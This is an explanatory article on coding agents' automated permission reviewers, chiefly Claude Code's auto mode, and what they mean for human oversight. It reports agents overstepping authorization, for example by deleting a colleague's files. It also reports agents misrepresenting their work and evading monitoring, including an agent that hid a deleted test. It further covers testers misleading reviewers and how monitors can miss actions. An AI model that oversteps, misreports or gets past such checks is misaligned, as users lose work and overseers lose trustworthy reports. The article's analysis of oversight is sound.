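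These percentages aren't a fair ranking of the reviewers, because each one judged only the actions its own agent proposed. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 unauthorized actions and Codex's proposed 84, so Claude Code's reviewer had fewer chances to miss one. Unauthorized changes remained after 13 of the 128 tasks with Claude Code, 54 with Codex, and 24 with Qwen Code.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the information the reviewers would have needed. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention who owns them. The reviewer approved the agent's attempt to delete a colleague's files.

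Silence about ownership isn't permission to delete a colleague's files, and Anthropic instructs its reviewer not to treat it as permission. A careful person would have asked first. The reviewer's mistake is understandable, though, because nobody had stated the rule, and a person who saw only the request and the command might have approved it too.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the same actions to a more capable model from each vendor, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 authorized actions, up from 23.

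More information didn't reduce the misses either. The researchers tested nine models in a common review procedure. The overall miss rate was 58% with the usual information, 62% with tool results added, and 59% when the models also received the current owner and status of each target. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't show whether the user meant to include colleagues' files. The results fit Anthropic's own finding that tool results didn't help its reviewer catch overreach.

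#### What one more sentence changes

The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and to a certain component. The reviewers judged the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Unauthorized actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
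|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the earlier ones because the researchers repeated the reviews. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of its 24 unauthorized actions in the original run, 10 in one repeat and 16 in another, so it can approve an action in one run and reject the same action in another.

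Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers hadn't simply become stricter. Some misses remained, partly because the reviewers couldn't see tool results. A command to cancel a job, for example, may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier tool result. In the common procedure, stating the limits didn't reduce misses on these cancellations until the models were also given tool results, and then the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%. Hiding tool results, as Anthropic does, protects against prompt injection, but it also prevents the reviewer from checking whether a command like this follows the rule it was given.

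Codex's reviewer sometimes identified an action as unauthorized by the user but approved it anyway because it rated the possible damage as small. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky.

The extra sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three products attempted the tasks again from the start, none of them proposed an unauthorized action in 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%.

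Yang and colleagues wrote these sentences from the answer key, so they were all complete and correct. Real users would leave things out, often because they hadn't thought of them. When Yan asked people to set limits in advance, they mostly chose to decide later. The agent could ask them instead, and one question about whose files to delete would be less tiring than a prompt for every deletion. But auto mode discourages clarifying questions so that the agent keeps working, which makes the agent less likely to ask for the information its reviewer lacks.

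### High-stakes changes

Willison objects that an 89% catch rate still lets 11% of dangerous actions through. How much that matters depends on scale. If 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, about one dangerous action would get through for a developer whose agent takes 10,000 reviewed actions, and about 110 for a company whose agents take a million.

Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. An average miss rate is a reasonable guide to accidents, but an attacker can look for the cases a reviewer gets wrong and exploit them. He described an attack that he didn't think any version of auto mode would stop. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on a reviewer's judgment.

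Trębacz and colleagues agree that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee, and their own testers misled it into approving commands. Codex's sandbox partly provides what Willison wants, since it limits what most commands can reach. But the reviewer can approve exceptions, and it allowed 713 of the 720 in OpenAI's illustration.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully, and that it shouldn't replace such review on high-stakes infrastructure. In its August post announcing auto mode as the default on several plans, Anthropic still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. It also warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

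A user can follow that advice in auto mode by adding an ask rule for a particular kind of command, such as one that publishes a website. Claude Code will then show a prompt for commands that match the rule. The rule can miss a command that is worded differently, but the user will see few enough prompts to spend some time on each one.

The user still has to understand what the command will do. A prompt that listed the live systems the Terraform command would delete would have given Grigorev a better chance of understanding this than one that showed only the command's text.

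## How wider autonomy became the default

In March 2026, Claude Code users had to turn on auto mode themselves. Six months later, new terminal and VS Code sessions started in it by default on every plan. OpenAI and Amazon also built automated reviewers, but their coding agents still ask the user for approval by default.

### From research preview to starting point

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Developers had to start Claude Code with a special option before they could choose it, and in the desktop app it stayed off until someone enabled it in the organization's settings. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments because the reviewer could still allow risky actions. It then extended auto mode in stages:

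| Date (2026) | Who could use auto mode, or started in it |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Team customers could turn it on |
| First week of June | Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could turn it on |
| July 10 | Those cloud customers no longer needed a special setting to use it |
| August 14 | New sessions on individual and Team plans started in it |
| September 25 | Interactive sessions through cloud providers started in it |
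| September 28 | Terminal and VS Code sessions started in it on every plan and provider |
| Late October | Most other Claude apps began to start in it on individual and Team plans |

The September dates come from Anthropic's change log, and the July date comes from *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026). In August, Anthropic said it planned to change the default for enterprise and cloud customers within about a month, but the change took roughly seven weeks.

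By the time auto mode was the default on the first plans, Anthropic had stopped listing isolation as a requirement and described a sandbox or container as extra protection. It had strengthened and tested the reviewer in the meantime, but a dangerous action the reviewer misses can do more damage on a developer's own laptop than in an isolated environment.

Anthropic called the ask-every-time mode "default" until early July, when it renamed the mode Manual, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*. The value `default` in a settings file still selects Manual mode, although Manual is no longer the default.

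Anthropic reversed one of its expansions of auto mode. On September 29, it made auto mode the default for some unattended runs, including those through cloud providers. On October 16, it returned them to Manual unless the person starting the run asks for auto mode. It gives no reason in the change log. Nobody is there to answer a prompt in an unattended run, so Manual mode limits the agent to actions that need no approval or that someone has already allowed.

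For cloud customers, the default also depends on the model. Anthropic supports auto mode for these customers only with newer models, and a session with an older model starts in Manual.

In November, Anthropic applied the same approach to agents that developers build for their own products. Claude Code's setup guide now applies a policy called "Judge risky actions" to a new agent's built-in tools unless the developer opts out.

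### People who never chose a mode

The software engineer Jeroen Vonk had already moved all his work into auto mode by June. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), he still saw the August change as different from his own choice, because a default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it".

The effect on a user depended on what they had done before:

- Someone who had never set a mode moved from Manual to auto mode automatically and saw a notice the first time.
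- Someone whose own settings named another mode, including bypass mode, kept it. Claude Code asked once whether they wanted to switch.
- Someone whose administrator had set a mode saw no change.

The automatic part of the change therefore only moved people from more prompts to fewer. Bypass users, whom Anthropic had designed auto mode to attract, moved only if they agreed to. Not every switch from Manual to auto mode loosened control. A user with an allow rule for all Python commands gained a reviewer for those commands, because auto mode sets such rules aside. But the change removed a check for users who had written no rules and had been reading the prompts.

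Anthropic also began to offer auto mode inside Claude Code's permission prompts. When a shell command needs approval in Manual mode, the prompt can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. This is convenient for users who already wanted to switch, but it presents the choice while the prompt is interrupting their work, when they may be thinking more about dismissing it than about which actions they want to allow in the future.

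The number of people using auto mode since August therefore isn't a good measure of how many wanted it. A better measure would be the share of Manual users who chose it while it was optional, or the share who switched back to Manual after the default changed. Anthropic's August announcement gives neither figure. The popularity of bypass mode is good evidence that some users wanted far fewer prompts, but it is much weaker evidence of what other users wanted, and they were the ones the new default was most likely to affect.

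### Codex, Kiro and other agents

OpenAI faced similar complaints but kept its default. Early guides to Codex describe three presets, suggest, auto-edit and full-auto. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) maps these to the current settings. Suggest corresponds to a read-only sandbox with frequent requests for approval, while full-auto never asks for approval but still limits the agent's changes to the project.

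OpenAI added Auto-review in late April. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") still advises people to start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review or Full Access in settings before that mode appears in the menu. Enabling a mode doesn't select it or change existing chats.

Amazon was even more cautious. It released Kiro's reviewer in November, initially only to paying users in two of its cloud regions, and the reviewer is off by default. Giri and Raina note that `trust-all-tools` remains available for anyone who wants no prompts.

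| Product | Main choices before automated review | Automated review added | Where a new user starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompts, a sandbox or bypass mode | March 2026 | Automated review |
| Codex | Prompts at the sandbox boundary, or Full Access | April 2026 | Prompts at the sandbox boundary |
| Kiro | Prompts, custom rules or `trust-all-tools` | November 2026 | Prompts |

VS Code, where many developers use GitHub Copilot, has its own automated review, but its default setting still asked for approval when a Visual Studio Magazine reporter tried it this year. The data company Snowflake has added an auto mode to its coding agent, CoCo. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that this mode isn't a security boundary and shouldn't be the only control in a sensitive environment. If the automated reviewer fails to respond, CoCo shows the user an ordinary prompt.

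Codex's sandbox may explain part of the difference. In OpenAI's illustration, only 7.2% of actions would have interrupted a user who answered the requests personally, less than half Kiro's prompt rate. OpenAI therefore had less need to change who answered the remaining requests.

Anthropic also considered sandboxing, which it called safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A sandbox can't check whether a permitted network connection serves the user's purpose. An automated reviewer can try to judge this, but it sometimes gets it wrong. Both companies were trying to interrupt people less, but they started with different approaches.

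### The reasons vendors give

Vendors have given several reasons for automated review, and not all of them justify making it the default.

Anthropic launched auto mode in March mainly to replace bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues made the same case for Codex, drawing some of their evidence from people at OpenAI, who are more likely to understand the risks but had still weakened their own protections. A "sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic had allowed every command that began with `python`. One person's configuration always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no approvals and no sandbox.

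This is a strong argument for offering automated review but a weaker one for making it the default, because people who never chose a mode weren't using bypass mode. To justify switching them, Anthropic also needs its reviewer to be better than they are at stopping dangerous actions. Anthropic says it is, relying largely on the study of paid testers, which has the limitations described earlier.

Another reason for wider autonomy is that approval prompts interrupt long unattended runs. In March, Anthropic said its cautious defaults prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. In August, it said auto mode made it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that approvals often made long background sessions impossible.

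Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a reason to reduce the number of permission prompts even if no user had complained, partly because of what they want to sell. A model that can work for seven hours is worth much less if it stops after four minutes to ask about a download. Where customers pay by usage, a company can also earn more when agents run longer, although neither company gives this as a motive.

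Kiro's developers gave the most weight to complaints, quoting users who wanted to stop approving every step. They also said approval prompts are valuable when the user has a real decision to make, which may be why Kiro's reviewer passes uncertain cases to the user.

Price may also have affected the defaults. The reviewer is a model, so each review costs money. When Anthropic announced the new default, it stopped charging customers on individual and Team plans for these reviews. Amazon counts Kiro's reviews against the customer's plan, so turning the feature on for everyone would have meant charging people for something they hadn't requested.

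Besides responding to tired users, OpenAI's researchers already wanted agents to have wider permissions. Trębacz and colleagues' long-term aim is agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees. They discuss this under a heading about the "far future", but add in a footnote that this may mean as soon as late 2026.

### Whether auto mode produces 25% more pull requests

Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship "about 25% more" pull requests. It doesn't say how many people it measured, over what period, or which group it compared them with. The simplest reading is that it compared them with people who didn't use auto mode.

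When Anthropic published the figure, auto mode was still optional for most of these customers. The people who had turned it on were probably more enthusiastic about coding agents and more likely to give them large amounts of work. They could have opened more pull requests than their colleagues even if auto mode had no effect.

Suppose that heavy users of coding agents open 12 pull requests a month and everyone else opens 6, whichever mode they use. If half of auto mode users are heavy users, auto mode users average 9 pull requests. If a fifth of other developers are heavy users, those developers average 7.2. Auto mode users then open 25% more pull requests, even though the mode has no effect on how many anyone opens.

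The real effect could also be larger than 25%. Some people may have adopted auto mode because prompts were slowing them down, in which case their output would have started below average. There is no way to tell without figures from before they switched.

The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of output. An agent working overnight might produce three pull requests that a colleague then has to read, correct or reject. Splitting one change into three parts triples the count without producing any more software. A useful comparison would include how many changes the team accepted, how many it later undid, and how much time people spent reviewing them.

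The staged rollout gave Anthropic an unusually good way to measure auto mode's effect on output. Auto mode became the default for Team customers on August 14, while most Enterprise customers stayed in Manual until late September. Anthropic could compare how much output changed over those weeks for people in each group who had never set a mode. Because Anthropic rather than users decided when the default changed, enthusiasm for auto mode would explain much less of any difference.

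The comparison would have to exclude Enterprise customers whose administrators turned auto mode on early. It would also have to end before September 28, the date of both the final change and Anthropic's release of a new default Sonnet model. The two kinds of organization could still differ in other ways, so their trends before August would need to match. Even so, it would be much better evidence than comparing people who chose auto mode with people who didn't.

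Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) also reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This figure mostly describes what auto mode does, since removing prompts necessarily lengthens the gaps between them. It doesn't measure whether people get more done during those gaps.

### How customers use auto mode

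Vorwerck also interviewed staff at three companies that had adopted auto mode. Their accounts describe in some detail what the people who wanted auto mode were trying to achieve. Anthropic chose and published these accounts, so they don't show how often customers were dissatisfied.

The best evidence of demand comes from Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Its engineers hated answering permission prompts, but its security and legal staff considered skipping them too dangerous. Before auto mode existed, the engineer Kai Zhou had begun to build a similar tool that sent each of the agent's pending actions to a small model. The model approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode arrived.

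Zhou built a prototype to replace the product's prompts before the vendor had a replacement of its own, which shows that some demand came from customers and not from the vendor's advertising. The prototype also shows what they wanted, because it still sent sensitive actions to a person and removed only the routine approvals.

Zhou now runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything inside it.

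Gusto adopted auto mode partly to stop its engineers from bypassing permission checks. Chad Kunsman, who works on its cloud systems, wanted the speed of bypass mode without its exposure to prompt injection. His sessions last about twenty minutes, so he didn't want auto mode for long overnight runs. He told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," and when he works on live infrastructure, he switches to a more restrictive mode and checks each tool call by hand.

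Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, whose agents can reach systems for sales, customer support and company data. Evan Magnussen, who manages the company's platform engineers, had grown tired of maintaining lists of approved commands and wanted a standard process that didn't depend on them.

Magnussen also configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Teams working on the company's most valuable intellectual property made the reviewer stricter or looser to suit their work. Magnussen said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without records of what the agents did.

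All three companies combined fewer routine prompts with limits on particular actions, but they disagreed about which actions to limit. Kunsman worried about live infrastructure, while Zhou and Magnussen worried about Claude speaking to other people on their behalf. A single default can't reflect all these concerns, so being able to change the default matters more in an organization than the initial setting might suggest.

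Adobe uses auto mode for a more specific job, with agents that build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Engineers still review the work, but at the end, when the pull requests are finished.

### What administrators can hold back

Individual users, who often have nobody to review such changes for them, received the new default first. Large customers received it later because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review it.

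Administrators can set a starting mode for the organization, which employees can still change during a session, or turn auto mode off, which removes it from the menu. Garner Health introduced auto mode by making it the starting mode, and a more cautious company could start everyone in Manual instead. If an administrator neither set a starting mode nor turned auto mode off, employees who hadn't set a mode themselves started in auto mode after September 28.

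Anthropic has made the ban more effective. If an administrator turns auto mode off while an agent is working, the running session now exits auto mode, whereas in earlier versions it could stay in that mode until the session ended. As with bypass mode, a project's settings file can't start a terminal session in auto mode.

OpenAI and GitHub offer similar controls. Organizations that buy these products evidently want to be able to stop their staff from giving agents wider autonomy, or vendors expect them to want this.

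While auto mode spread to more users, the list of actions it blocks grew. In June, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*, Anthropic added blocks for git commands that discard a user's unsaved work when the user hasn't asked for that. Anthropic now lists more than forty kinds of action that the reviewer blocks by default, compared with more than twenty rules in March. The two lists may divide actions differently, so the number of restrictions hasn't necessarily doubled.

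Some of the blocks protect human review. Auto mode stops Claude from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. It also stops Claude from launching another agent with approvals and isolation turned off, a configuration much like the one OpenAI found among its own staff.

Organizations can also add to the few actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve, even if an employee asks for them. In late October, Anthropic added an optional setting that, in every mode, stops Claude's file-editing tools from changing anything outside the project. In November, it added another that interrupts people less by giving the agent less freedom, blocking actions that would otherwise wait for a person to answer a prompt.

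### The companies' own staff

The people who build these agents use the same modes. Auto mode is the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. At OpenAI, Auto-review accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token usage by late April, and its share was still growing. Amazon's staff used Kiro's reviewer for two weeks before the public launch.

This is some evidence that the companies believe their own claims about the reviewers, because a mistake could delete their research or leak their code. OpenAI's security teams also had to accept Auto-review before staff could rely on it. OpenAI's figure is less informative about how many people use it, because long runs process more tokens and a minority of staff with very long sessions could account for most of the usage.

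AI companies' internal use of agents is a poor guide to how safe the default is for everyone else. These companies have security teams, monitoring and colleagues who can explain why an agent did something strange. A freelance developer on an individual plan may have none of these. Staff who use agents all day may also find interruptions more frustrating than most customers do, and they help decide what the product should do. Some of the demand for fewer prompts comes from inside the companies.

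### Fewer restrictions or different ones

User demand helps explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all built automated reviewers, but not why only Anthropic made its reviewer the default. Users of all three products disliked frequent prompts, so the difference must come largely from the vendors' own choices about safety, cost and what their agents should be able to do. The third link in the claim, that vendors respond to users who turn prompts off by making wider autonomy standard, describes Anthropic well, while OpenAI and Amazon responded by adding an option.

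Individual users and organizations also seem to have wanted different things. Users who complained about prompts mostly asked for fewer interruptions, without saying which limits should replace them. The organizations in Vorwerck's interviews mostly wanted different restrictions. They stopped requiring approval for routine commands but kept control over production systems, messages to other people, or finished code.

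Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued for a similar exchange. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that he wants companies to treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and wants an authorized person to always be able to stop a model mid-task. Companies limit which systems an employee can enter, keep records, and revoke access when something goes wrong, rather than approving each command the employee types.

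OpenAI's researchers also compare agents to employees, but they use the comparison to argue for eventually giving agents more permissions. Nadella uses it to point out that companies don't fully trust employees either. Under Nadella's comparison, a company can reasonably remove most permission prompts if it has the other controls in place. Anthropic's new default removes the prompts for everyone who hasn't chosen otherwise, including people who have set up none of those controls.

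## Whether fewer prompts mean less oversight

Oversight is people's ability to know what an agent is doing and to prevent, stop or undo it. Permission prompts provide some of that ability, but only to users who read them, and other controls can provide much of the rest. Removing the prompts can therefore reduce a user's oversight greatly or hardly at all, depending on whether they were reading the prompts and what other controls they have.

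### Four parts of oversight and five cases

Oversight of a coding agent has four parts:

- knowing what the agent is doing, or finding out soon enough to act on it
- stopping a harmful action before it runs or before it finishes
- undoing the damage afterwards
- having someone who answers for the result and can change how the agent works

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade the payment software of an online shop. The job takes 300 commands, and one of them would delete the live customer database. The outcome depends on how the developer supervises the agent:

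| Arrangement | What the developer knows | What could stop the deletion | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, approved unread | That the agent is busy | The developer, who isn't looking | The developer, who approved it |
| A sandbox and no prompts | The finished code, and the log if they read it | The sandbox, if it keeps commands away from the database | Whoever set the sandbox's limits |
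| An automated reviewer | The finished code and any blocked actions | The reviewer, if it recognizes the danger | The developer, although a model made the decision |
| Approval of a plan only | The intended approach | The developer, if the plan mentions the deletion | The developer, at least for the plan |
| Watching and interrupting | Each command as it runs | The developer, if the command is slow enough | The developer |

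The developer with 300 prompts nominally has the most control, but reading them all would take about 80 minutes at the 16.3 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' participants typically needed for a short prompt. If the developer doesn't read them, the prompts do little except record who approved the deletion. A manager who sees 300 approvals may then wrongly assume that somebody checked.

With a sandbox, the developer sees less but the database is safer, because the limits hold whether or not anyone is paying attention. This stops working if the job needs the live database. Someone then has to give the agent access, and the sandbox can't block disastrous changes while allowing necessary ones.

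Reviewing a plan lets the developer reject a bad approach before the agent spends hours on it. But a plan to move customer records to a new format may not mention deleting the old ones, and nobody checks the commands the agent runs after the plan is approved.

A developer who watches an agent can notice it heading in the wrong direction and interrupt it, and experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than beginners. Watching works best for mistakes that build up slowly. A command can delete a database before the developer has finished reading it, and a developer who is asleep can't interrupt an overnight run.

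None of the five arrangements would restore the database. That requires a backup the agent can't delete, which works equally well whether or not developers read their prompts. Prompts mainly help developers know what the agent is doing and stop it, so removing them doesn't affect the ability to undo damage.

### Attention as a limited budget

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a person's attention as a budget that every prompt uses up:

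1. A filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run without a prompt. The rest go to a person.
3. The person catches every danger until they have answered a certain number of prompts, which is their capacity.
4. Each prompt after that lowers their catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

If *n* is the number of prompts answered and *C* is the person's capacity, then once *n* exceeds *C*:

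catch rate = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*), but never less than 0.2

Someone with a capacity of 25 would catch every danger up to the 25th prompt, but the share caught would fall to half by the 50th and stay at a fifth from the 65th onward.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. The filter may let them run without asking, or the tired person may approve them. A lower threshold makes the filter's mistakes rarer, but it also produces more prompts and therefore more mistakes by the person. Turan simulated this with 125 example actions:

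| Prompts before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about every action is worse in each row, but the safest policy still prompts for approval on about two-thirds of actions. Turan deliberately chose difficult examples and labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary coding, so a good filter could skip many more harmless prompts, and the safest policy would probably prompt for a much smaller share of actions.

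Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that people tire, since the study simulated fatigue instead of measuring it. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is generous, since Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Which actions count as dangerous is also debatable. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The model labeled 87 actions safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and 45 as the "cautious" one.

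Attackers could exploit a reviewer's limited attention. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 routine ones. If the filter asks about 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If the filter asks about only 26%, the reviewer still catches it, and the attack starts to work only at about 100 routine actions. This assumes the filter sends the malicious action to the reviewer, which becomes less likely as the filter becomes more permissive.

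### A worked example

Anthropic's figures allow a simpler calculation that assumes people are less reliable reviewers. Suppose people catch 5% of dangerous commands when software asks them constantly and 17% when it asks rarely, and that a filter passes 89% of dangerous commands to a person and lets the other 11% run.

Out of 100 dangerous commands, a person who has to answer every prompt would catch 5. With the filter, 89 would reach the person, who would catch 17% of them, or about 15. Asking rarely would therefore stop three times as many dangers, even though the filter lets some through. In general, asking rarely is safer if:

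share of dangers passed on × catch rate when asked rarely > catch rate when asked constantly

At these catch rates, the filter would need to show the user only about 30% of the dangerous actions to do as well as asking about every action.

The example takes all three figures from studies that measured something slightly different. The testers who caught 17% were early in their sessions, which isn't quite the same as being asked rarely. The 89% is the share of commands that auto mode blocked, not the share it passed to a person. The improvement from 5% to 17% might also be smaller in practice, since Yan's participants did no better when a model removed eight harmless prompts.

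The filter has the opposite effect on a reviewer who doesn't tire. Someone who catches 90% of dangerous actions no matter how many prompts they see would catch only 80% with the filter, because 11% of those actions would never reach them. Whether the filter makes a user safer therefore depends on how much repeated prompts tire them.

Catching 15% is still poor. If the filter blocked the 89 commands instead of asking about them, it would stop about six times as many as the person did. Auto mode blocks first and lets the user lift many of those blocks afterwards, so if a tired user isn't paying attention, the dangerous command stays blocked. But it also blocks some harmless commands that a person would have approved.

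### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions with manual approval and with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis.

A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

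Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the paid testers, these users were doing their own work, so a lack of real stakes can't explain the result.

But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more readily, the gap could appear even if both modes were equally safe. In this invented example, it flags every session with serious harm, along with many harmless ones:

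| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm that the user hadn't asked for | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The pipeline might flag auto mode sessions more often because they are longer, or because a blocked action looks suspicious. If it instead flags them less often, the real gap is wider than published. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the criteria for flagging them, so there is no way to tell which it does.

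Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't. If they were more experienced or had better safeguards, auto mode would look safer than it was. Its lower rate of harm would instead understate its safety if they used it for longer and riskier tasks.

Even in manual sessions, some harmful commands may have run without a prompt, because almost half of active users had written allow rules. Damage from a command that ran under a broad rule is evidence against the rule rather than human review. Users may also have knowingly approved some harmful actions they hadn't asked for. Anthropic's comparison doesn't separate either case from prompts that people approved without reading.

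Using a model as the grader could also bias the comparison toward auto mode. When auto mode's reviewer misses an overreach, it has often treated something the user said as consent. A grader with the same tendency would count the action as requested and miss the same overreach. Even if the grader were right most of the time, these errors would make auto mode look safer than it was.

A better comparison would draw at random from all user sessions and have people grade a sample without knowing which mode each session used. The sample would have to be large because serious harm is rare. The staged rollout of auto mode could reduce the problem of users choosing their own mode. For now, Anthropic's comparison is modest evidence that auto mode doesn't cause more serious harm than manual approval, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much harm auto mode prevents.

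### What people can lose

People who read every prompt carefully have the most obvious complaint about automated review, because it removes a check that was working. They can restore that check in their settings, but only if they notice the new default. A manager may not know which employees had been reading the prompts.

Agents on long runs also do more while nobody is watching. Each mistake can do more damage than before, because companies are giving agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier.

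Anthropic's answer is to limit how much damage an agent can do instead of relying on a person to approve each step. Limiting access works well when the agent doesn't need dangerous permissions, but less well when its job is to maintain a service it could take down.

After a long run, many users will learn what happened from the agent's own summary, which may be wrong. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organization Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent's report said it had finished converting a set of tests but omitted that it had deleted a test it couldn't convert.

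A user who approved each file edit could have noticed the deletion as it happened. The user could also find it afterwards by comparing the old code with the new, which may be easier than reviewing dozens of separate edits. A second model could check the summary against the record of what the agent did. These checks require keeping records and inspecting them, and most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey didn't keep or audit logs.

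People may also understand less of the work they are responsible for. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the agent favored an option the researchers had assigned at random, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time.

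Because the assignment was random, the merits of the options can't explain why the analysts agreed with the agent so often. If each choice had two options and the agent had no influence, they would have matched it only about half the time. The result is especially relevant to plan approval, because a user can read a whole plan and approve it deliberately even though the agent has, in effect, made the main decisions.

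More permission prompts probably wouldn't help much with this. When an agent asks to run a command, the analyst decides whether the command may run, not whether the analysis should measure something else. The agent could lay out the reasonable options before recommending one, or ask the analyst to choose first. The analyst would then get more questions at the few points that need judgment, even if they saw fewer prompts overall.

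#### Agent and reviewer from the same company

Using one model to check another creates what Wang and colleagues call a circular dependency, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer in the same way. Claude Code and Codex each come from a company that also makes the reviewer, publishes the reviewer's test results, and benefits when customers let the agent run longer.

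Anthropic partly addresses the technical concern by hiding the agent's explanations and tool results from the reviewer. Using another company's model, as Cursor does, would provide more separation. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as all three vendors' reviewers did in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Wang and colleagues also argue that no model can fully replace the user, because requests are imprecise and only the user knows some of what is missing. This is a strong reason to let people set limits and make the important decisions, but a much weaker one to make them approve every command. Wang and colleagues consider runtime approval too burdensome in its current form and recommend combining automated filtering with human judgment where it matters.

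They supported their view by noting that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic has since made automated review the default. People can still set limits in Claude Code, but industry practice now supports their view less strongly.

### How Anthropic oversees its own agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published measures of how well it oversees agents on its own systems. Its staff work mostly without permission prompts, so the measures show what one company uses instead of prompts. One reason to measure this oversight, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that people give work to agents, which then pass dozens of separate tasks to other agents.

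The measures cover the share of agent activity that passes through a monitor, how long reviews take, and how often the monitor intervenes or sends something for review. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* ("Anthropic publishes three measures of the pace of its internal AI development"), gives the results for August. The monitor covered 100% of agent actions and blocked 0.002% of them. People reviewed about 50 cases a week, while about 30,000 agents ran at the same time on Anthropic's most popular internal platform alone.

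Fifty cases a week are few enough for people to examine each one properly, which is the main advantage of asking rarely. But those cases are useful only if the monitor picks the right ones. Even a monitor that allowed everything could have 100% coverage, because coverage measures whether the monitor receives every action, not whether it recognizes the dangerous ones. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of their bad behavior.

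Park says that outsiders would need to know how often the monitor detects known types of misbehavior, and that independent testers should try to get bad actions past it. These tests would measure the monitor's catch rate. Most discussions of human approval don't include a catch rate for the human reviewers.

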